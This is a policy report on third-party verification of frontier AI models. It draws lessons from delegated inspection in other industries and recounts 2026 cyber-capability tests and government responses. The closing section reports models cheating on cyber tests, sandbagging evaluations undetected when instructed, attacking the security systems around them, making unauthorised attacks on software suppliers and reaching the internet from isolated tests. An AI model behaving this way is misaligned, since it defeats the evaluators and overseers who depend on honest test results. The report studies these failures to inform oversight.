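In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but warn that "momentum is outpacing design". Companies are signing agreements with evaluators, and legislators are creating licences, before anyone has settled how to certify an evaluator or prove that a test measures what it is supposed to. Meanwhile, the leading laboratories release a new model about every two months.

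Most bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but Kalkar and colleagues would have verifiers also serve the businesses, schools and public bodies that use AI. In their example, an employer uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need a verifier. A favourable finding would apply only to a particular version of the system in a particular setting.

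This rule works well for products but is a poor guide to frontier safety. A verifier that spends months studying how a tutoring program affects children will learn little about whether an unreleased model can escape from a test. With so few qualified people, the two jobs could also compete for staff. The paper partly addresses this by proposing to license each IVO only for defined kinds of work, so a specialist in education would not check a model's hacking ability. It was written by people at organisations that study AI in everyday use, which may explain some of their enthusiasm for a wider remit.

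One proposal for access would require the verifier to write a plan before testing begins, setting out its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. If the developer objected, it could suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

The paper's funding plan differs most from current practice. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose a qualified verifier for each job and pay it as it completed agreed stages. The verifier would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

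Legislators would decide which risks need checking, and regulators and courts would decide what to do about the verifiers' findings. The oversight body could be a non-profit, which would protect it from political pressure and exempt it from government pay limits. It would license the verifiers and inspect their work but would not evaluate AI systems itself.

Most of the institutions in this plan do not exist, and building them all before starting would take years, so the paper proposes a gradual approach. An authority could already check a verifier's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, and add requirements on methods as researchers validate them. Verifiers would have to disclose when they have no reliable method for answering a question.

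### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer that chooses its own verifier can look for a lenient one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are five licensed verifiers, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a weak safety plan. A developer that must accept the first result has a 10 percent chance of getting a weak plan passed. If it can privately try all five and publish only the best result, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one of the five is deliberately lenient, the developer is almost certain to get a pass.

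Supporters of IVOs reply that the authority could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. This would help, but the authority would first have to notice the leniency, and a bad verification may look fine for years until something goes wrong. Inspectors could find some cases sooner by checking a random sample of verifiers' work. Legislators could also require developers to disclose every verifier they hire, including any they dismiss before the work is finished, so that developers could not hide failed attempts at verification.

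Taking the choice of verifier away from developers, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, is a more complete answer. There is plenty of evidence from older industries in which companies choose and pay their own inspectors, and most of it supports taking that choice away. The fund's administrator would have considerable power, and developers would have good reason to lobby it, so its rules for assigning work would need to be public. Developers could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but they could not pick the replacement.

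### Access on the developer's terms

Private evaluators also depend on developers for evidence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack was planned to take two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the first data had limitations. The company did more than it had to, but the investigation depended on its willingness to do so.

Nguyen and colleagues note that companies typically grant access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that writes a harsh report about one model might therefore lose access to the next, and would understand this without an explicit threat. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the field's independence even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their use of outside evaluators.

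One argument is that developers benefit from being evaluated because customers, investors and insurers want reassurance. This gives a company a reason to hire an evaluator, but not necessarily to share the most damaging evidence. The incentive is also weak for a company that has no outside customers for its most capable model.

Changing what a verifier may conclude would do more to prevent a company from passing by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues would let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a finding. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model but will not show the logs. The verifier would report the claim as unverified under the first rule, while the auditor could count the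 refusal against the company under the second.

Both rules work only if someone who reads the report will act on it. Even public auditors can fail to get the information they need when a private company holds it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan, where an unemployment agency relied on a contractor for data about its automated system. The state's auditor general asked for information but did not get complete, credible answers on time. An arbitrator could solve this problem for AI, but only if a law made its decisions binding on developers. Otherwise, a verifier may end up "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase the paper quotes.

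### What private testers cannot know

Private testers lack the classified knowledge that helps government testers judge advice on weapons. A private biologist can check whether a model's advice on growing a dangerous virus is accurate, but could still pass a model that would alarm a government expert, or object to advice that any determined attacker could already find.

Security clearances would solve part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at the highest level would probably need government involvement, and possibly cleared staff, to get such information. But a cleared evaluator may be unable to publish its most important finding. It would also depend less on the developer but more on the government, which can withdraw the clearance.

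Secrecy also creates a risk for evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. A non-profit with 20 employees would struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Its tests could also be dangerous, since the answer key to a good test on biological weapons contains information that should not spread.

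This objection is decisive for a few subjects but fairly weak for the rest. An evaluator does not need state secrets to find out whether a model deceives its operators, whether a company's monitoring works or whether its staff follow the company's safety plan. Private evaluators could do most of that work and leave the tests that depend on weapons secrets to government laboratories.

### What the state would still have to do

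A state that relied on private verifiers would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kalkar and colleagues would not let verifiers decide which risks justify intervention, because verifiers are not elected. But a verifier needs some standard to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and if the state does not set one, the verifier will probably use the developer's.

The state would also need the power to compel access and to read the full report, not just a redacted copy like the one Illinois officials will receive. At least one public office should have a secure room, staff with suitable clearances and a right to see everything the verifier saw.

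Checking the verifiers takes technical skill as well as legal power, because paperwork alone will not show that a test was too easy. Kalkar and colleagues would have other private verifiers repeat the tests and keep the oversight body out of evaluation, so that it never judges its own work. A state testing institute such as AISI could repeat the tests without that conflict, provided that a different body issued the licences.

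The institute would need to recheck only a sample of the assessments. If five developers each had two assessments a year, it could choose two of the ten at random after the verifiers had finished and rerun the most important tests from each. Every assessment would then have a one-in-five chance of being rechecked. This would take far fewer staff than testing every model, but they would need to be as skilled as the verifiers and have the same access.

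Finally, a public authority would have to decide how to respond to a bad result. A verifier can withhold its approval, but a developer that does not need it can release the model anyway. If a verifier found a serious danger two days before a launch, an official would have two days to understand the finding, hear the company's objections and decide whether to delay the release, and would need the legal power to do so.

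## Other industries: what happens when inspection is delegated

Governments let companies choose, pay or even employ their own inspectors long before anyone proposed licensed verifiers for AI. Economists and official inquiries have studied the results in several industries. The strongest evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with what was in the smoke and waste water.

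### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor can lose its licence for filing a false report, and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when taking the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

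Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
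- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the repeat measurements showed 59 percent over it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

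The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests the main problem was how plants hired and paid auditors, rather than a shortage of honest people.

Pollution also fell at plants in the new system, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, but they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

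Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Better audits seem to have done little where a serious penalty was unlikely.

### Copying the reforms with few evaluators

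Brundage and colleagues cite the experiment as rare evidence on alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors, though they do not recommend a particular alternative for AI. The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, and copying only one might not work because they support one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings.

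Central payment would be the easiest change to copy because it works as well with five evaluators as with fifty. A law would have to require developers to contribute, and the fee would have to be high enough to cover a thorough test.

Random assignment is harder with AI because there are fewer evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the study's first year, while only one or two AI evaluators might be qualified to test for biological risks. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. A public authority could, for example, assign an AI evaluator for three years and bar the developer from dismissing it. The developer then couldn't replace an evaluator that criticised it, and this protection was probably more important in Gujarat than the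 randomness itself.

Rechecks deter cheating less when each evaluator does only a few jobs. Suppose the state rechecks one in five audits at random. An auditor who falsified reports on ten plants would have about an 89 percent chance of being rechecked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator that did two assessments a year and falsified both would have only a 36 percent chance. To match the 89 percent, the state would have to recheck about two-thirds of all assessments, which would remove much of the saving from using private evaluators.

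Pollution readings also follow a standard method, so two competent laboratories should get similar numbers. AI testing has not reached that point. Singapore and South Korea, for example, got very different scores for the same agent on the same tasks. A recheck that disagreed with the original result would therefore not prove the first evaluator careless. The developer might also have changed the model between the two tests. Checkers could avoid some of these problems by examining the first evaluator's settings and transcripts before rerunning any tests.

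The accuracy bonus is the change least suited to AI at present. In Gujarat, a repeat reading was a good measure of actual pollution, and the jump in reported pollution when the bonus began suggests that it helped. In AI, the bonus would reward an evaluator for agreeing with the second tester, even if both had missed the same danger.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it leaves part of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, some employees, called "authorized representatives", could decide on the FAA's behalf whether a system met the agency's rules, while remaining on Boeing's payroll.

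The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor, and pilots were largely unaware that the software existed.

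*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how these flaws got past the FAA. In 2013 an authorized representative agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would help to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but did not pass these concerns on to the FAA.

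Boeing did not tell the FAA about a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to report the test.

Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing case as a warning for AI. They report that in internal surveys, 39 percent of Boeing's representatives felt undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

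The FAA's own staff also came under pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's urging. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Employing inspectors directly in government therefore does not guarantee their independence from a powerful company.

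The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to World of Aviation's summary of the findings, the FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees, who had to certify aircraft and also supervise the Boeing staff doing the same work.

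Commercial flying became exceptionally safe while the FAA was delegating more and more of its work, so these failures do not show that delegation always fails. Boeing's engineering mistakes and its rush to compete with Airbus also helped cause the 737 MAX crashes. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification for safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections, but it kept delegation.

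### What the 737 MAX suggests for AI

A government that relies on developers' own safety tests could easily end up like the FAA, with conclusions that its staff cannot judge. Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company would be more independent than Boeing's representatives because someone else would employ them. But they would need the right to take serious concerns directly to a public official, since a warning that stays inside the company may have no effect.

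The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The inspector general found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models, and still lists the recommendation to update the relevant rule as open. The EU's Code of Practice carries a similar risk, because developers can skip outside evaluation of models they judge as safe as earlier ones. A seemingly minor change, such as giving an existing model new tools, could make it dangerous.

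Aviation has some advantages that AI lacks. Aircraft certification takes months, whereas outside evaluators of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks. A crash is also hard to overlook. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but they could not withdraw a model whose weights people had already downloaded. China, the EU and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States, which followed three days after the second crash.

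Aircraft manufacturing and frontier AI development each have very few firms. This put pressure on the FAA to keep Boeing in business, and a government overseeing about five frontier developers would face similar pressure to keep each of them in business.

### Ratings paid for by the seller

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or bank that sells a bond usually chooses the agency that rates it and pays for the rating. Kalkar and colleagues cite this arrangement as a warning to people designing AI verification. Before the 2008 financial crisis, if one agency would not give a package of risky mortgages the top grade, a bank could try another. Investors relied on the grades, and many of these packages lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

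The collapse alone does not prove that the agencies favoured their clients, because they might honestly have misjudged the housing market. Two studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues help distinguish between these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Some people in the agency therefore seem to have understood the risks better than the ratings team did.

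Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, as one would expect if it was protecting its income. Neither study was an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so other differences between the teams or agencies may explain part of the results.

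Reputation did not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditors to care about accuracy because their reputations depend on it, provided someone manages their conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation works better in a market with few auditors, but they conclude from recent American experience that even a very concentrated market needs regulatory oversight. Reputation alone may therefore not be enough to keep a small group of well-known AI evaluators honest.

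Reformers have mostly kept the arrangement in which issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies charged for ratings in advance. An agency could then keep its fee after a bad rating, but the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

Accountancy had a similar problem. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before its collapse. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to oversee auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to clients. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported this. To avoid the same conflict of interest, Kalkar and colleagues would bar AI verifiers from selling advice to the companies they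 assess.

Someone other than the issuer could pay. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural customers for AI audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer loses no more than its policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for tests for catastrophic risks whose damage would far exceed that limit.

Investors can also see over time which bond ratings were wrong, because borrowers either repay or default. Frontier AI mostly lacks this check. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, people may not discover the mistake until an attack.

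Consumer product testing shows how private inspection can work under better conditions. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. It and similar organisations have developed their tests over many decades. In the EU, retailers and insurers want evidence of testing, while public authorities check products on sale and can order a recall. A bad test is therefore likely to be discovered eventually, and the product can be recalled.

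### Drug makers' fees and government reviewers

Governments can also employ inspectors directly and make industry pay. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug makers have paid fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The companies run the clinical trials, but FDA staff examine the results and decide whether a drug can go on sale. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees as a model for AI because the companies pay for the review but do not make the decision.

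In return for the money, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would review applications. It hired more reviewers, and approvals became much faster.

Some researchers have found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, but others dispute this. Harder cases may take longer to review, which could explain some of the pattern. Still, it is plausible that reviewers short of time approved some drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

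Industry money can pay for government expertise in AI without letting a company choose its inspector. If five developers split AISI's annual budget of about £66 million equally, each would pay about £13 million. Money would not be enough if civil-service pay rules still prevented the agency from hiring the people it needed. With so few companies paying, the agency would also need compulsory fees and a reserve.

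Deadlines could do more harm in AI than in medicine. When the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, a developer could release its model if government testers did not finish in time. A fee system with that rule would give developers a reason to press for short deadlines. Drug makers already help negotiate the FDA's targets when Congress renews the fees every five years.

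Drug reviewers also have better evidence than AI testers. A clinical trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, and the drug stays the same after approval. AI testers have no equally settled way to show that a model is safe, and the developer may update it within weeks. Fees could pay for more tests and for research into better ones, but officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

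Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, at the firm's expense. Either the firm or the authority appoints the expert. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Such a power might suit a country with few AI testers, because the regulator could order a review when a developer's report looked doubtful, without employing enough people to test every model. It would still need staff who knew enough to notice the doubtful report, choose the right expert and understand the findings.

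## The 2026 cyber tests: from a risk rating to a government decision

In April 2026 the best AI models could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended test network. By December they could break into a hardened one almost every time they tried. Developers, evaluators and governments all reacted, but they seldom had a written rule already in place for how to respond to such a finding.

### Anthropic restricts a model

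In April Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. Although no law required it to limit access, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in software.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards completed it in two of ten attempts, and that AISI's ranges at the time had no active defenders.

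Britain responded with advice from the AI Security Institute, which urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. In the United States, officials' alarm about Mythos led to the executive order of 2 June on reviewing new models.

### The June export directive

Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an order that took both off the market.

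Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company that it needs an export licence without publishing a rule. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models, including to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, even its own employees. American export rules do not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, although some reports described the order as a ban on non-citizens.

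The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, says the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act. It is debatable whether the act reaches that far, because Fable's customers used the model over the internet and never received a copy. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to control access to a model as well as the model itself.

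The government was worried that jailbreaks could bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concern, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Although the letter covered only foreigners, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not tell which were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

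The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). When the department issued the directive, officials were still seven weeks from finishing their framework for reviewing new models, so they had no agreed threshold to apply.

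### OpenAI's two risk levels

The next warning came from a developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two levels of dangerous capability:

- **High** means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases the model.
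- **Critical** means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must also have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

"Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in the American state laws is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. If a model gets there before OpenAI has specified safeguard and security standards for that level, the company's policy is to "halt further development".

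OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management decides, a board committee oversees the decision, and no government has a say. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if they are available and it thinks a case warrants them.

Critics had doubted that the framework would bind OpenAI. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argued that the framework did not commit the company to any particular safety practice.

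### From warning to release in 27 days

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to test the model with government agencies and safety organisations. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue.

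OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the rating was based on automated tests and on work by experts, who found that Astra could break into a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, was more cautious. It concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". There is no agreed standard for what counts as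 hardened, so these findings may not conflict.

OpenAI slowed down at considerable cost, but it did not halt development altogether. *Path to Astra* also attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face hack rather than the rating. OpenAI could reply that it specified the missing standards in August and was then free to continue. Among other things, it isolated its test environments and began monitoring everything Astra did with tools. If staff could not rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the activity. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

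However, OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August the company was still planning that update, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023. Outsiders therefore had no earlier published standard with which to compare Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI itself had decided that its own rule applied and that it had complied.

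The company first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later. No government is publicly known to have restricted the release. The NSA's threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's director designated Astra a covered model.

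### AISI's hardest test

AISI published the most demanding outside check on 1 December, when GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were already on sale. AISI's new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its designers planted no route in. The testers gave each model one goal, to take control of the research systems, and no guidance on how.

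| | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably refer to the fastest run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

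The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
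- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

On the other hand, better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as evidence that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. The results also seem to fit OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models worked from a general goal and devised new techniques, which closely matches the second way of reaching that level. It is less clear how the models would fare against a company whose security team was watching.

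The NCSC responded the same day. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks, expose less to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). As in April, the British government directed its action at potential victims because it had no specific power over the models.

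### One finding, five sets of rules

Suppose a tester made the same finding about a new model a week before its launch. The table shows which steps would be mandatory and which ones officials could choose to take.

| | What must follow | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nothing | AISI can warn the developer and ministers, and the NCSC can advise defenders |
| United States (federal) | Nothing under the June order, which is voluntary | The NSA can designate the model, the government can ask for up to 30 days' access, and the Commerce Department can try to require an export licence |
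| European Union | The developer must assess and reduce the risk | The Commission can demand information, test the model, request a restriction or recall, and fine a developer that refuses |
| California | A large developer must follow its own safety framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments | The attorney general can sue over a breach, but cannot stop a launch because the model is dangerous |
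| China | A public chatbot needs registration, but the required tests do not measure hacking ability | The CAC can refuse registration or suspend a service under rules written for other purposes |

No official in any of the five places has to act on the finding. The existing duties fall on the developer and mostly let it decide what is safe enough.

California's law comes closest to giving a company's rating legal force, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a fine would depend on which document counts as the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says it applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, some of which goes beyond what the law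 requires. A court might therefore have to decide whether the promise to halt development was legally binding or only company policy.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A government that wanted to write a trigger would have to choose a cut-off. The example below uses invented figures to show what that choice depends on.

Testers run each new model through a cyber range ten times and flag it if it succeeds at least five times. One new model in ten is dangerous. A dangerous model succeeds in 60 percent of runs and a harmless one in 20 percent. If the runs are independent, the testers will catch 83.4 percent of the dangerous models (the hit rate, *h*) and wrongly flag 3.3 percent of the harmless ones (the false-alarm rate, *f*).

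With *p* as the share of new models that are dangerous, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged model is dangerous:

*p* × *h* ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] = 0.1 × 0.834 ÷ (0.1 × 0.834 + 0.9 × 0.033) ≈ 74 percent

Whether to delay the flagged model depends on the costs. Suppose a dangerous model, once released, has a 1 percent chance of causing an attack that costs $200 billion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Suppose also that a month's delay, during which the developer strengthens its safeguards and defenders fix flaws, would prevent a fifth of that harm, or $400 million, but would cost $150 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 150 ÷ 400, or 37.5 percent.

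At a cut-off of five, the average gain per model tested is about $16 million, which is 0.1 × 0.834 × $250 million for dangerous models minus 0.9 × 0.033 × $150 million for false alarms. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an attack ten times as likely.

| Successes needed for a flag | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Chance a flagged model is dangerous | Average gain | Average gain if an attack is ten times as likely |
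|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.8% | 32.2% | 25% | −$19 million | $337 million |
| 4 | 94.5% | 12.1% | 46% | $7 million | **$348 million** |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.3% | 74% | **$16 million** | $317 million |
| 6 | 63.3% | 0.6% | 92% | $15 million | $243 million |

Five successes is the best cut-off at first. A cut-off of four does worse because it also delays models with exactly four successes. Such a model has only about a 12 percent chance of being dangerous, below the break-even point of 37.5 percent, so delaying it does more harm than good. The average chance across all models with four or more successes is 46 percent, but models with much higher scores raise that average.

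If an attack is ten times as likely, the break-even point falls to 3.75 percent and the best cut-off to four. The cut-off also falls to four if half of all new models are dangerous and the other original assumptions hold. A regulator should therefore lower the cut-off as models become more dangerous, and raise it if delays become more expensive.

The harm a delay prevents is the hardest number to estimate. The AI Security Institute regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so holding back one company's model may gain little time. Delay can also keep a useful tool from defenders. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers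 had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

The rise came soon afterwards. On 24 November the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploited known weaknesses. Delaying Astra would probably have done little to stop them.

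### Why a rating can mislead

The calculation also assumes that officials know the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They do not, because testers have no set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless on which to try a test.

Mistakes in the set-up can raise or lower a score. The router error in Zero Energy made the task easier, so the perfect scores probably overstate how often the models would succeed from the intended starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, which suggests the improvement between generations is real. OpenAI reports that a model got online during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate from the internet. A model with internet access may look up an answer it could not have worked out.

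Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test's contents had leaked into the model's training data, which can inflate scores. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Cheating, which AISI found in its own cyber tests, can also inflate scores.

Underperformance is harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, it could. The company has not reported that Astra did this unprompted in its cyber tests. Still, a good score is stronger evidence than a bad one, because a model can hide a skill but cannot fake a break-in that testers have checked. A trigger that cleared models because of low scores would therefore rely on the weaker evidence.

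Two careful tests can also support opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI put models in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the AI Security Institute published results from a different simulation, in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be correct, since a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, so a government that had seen only the first would have been too reassured.

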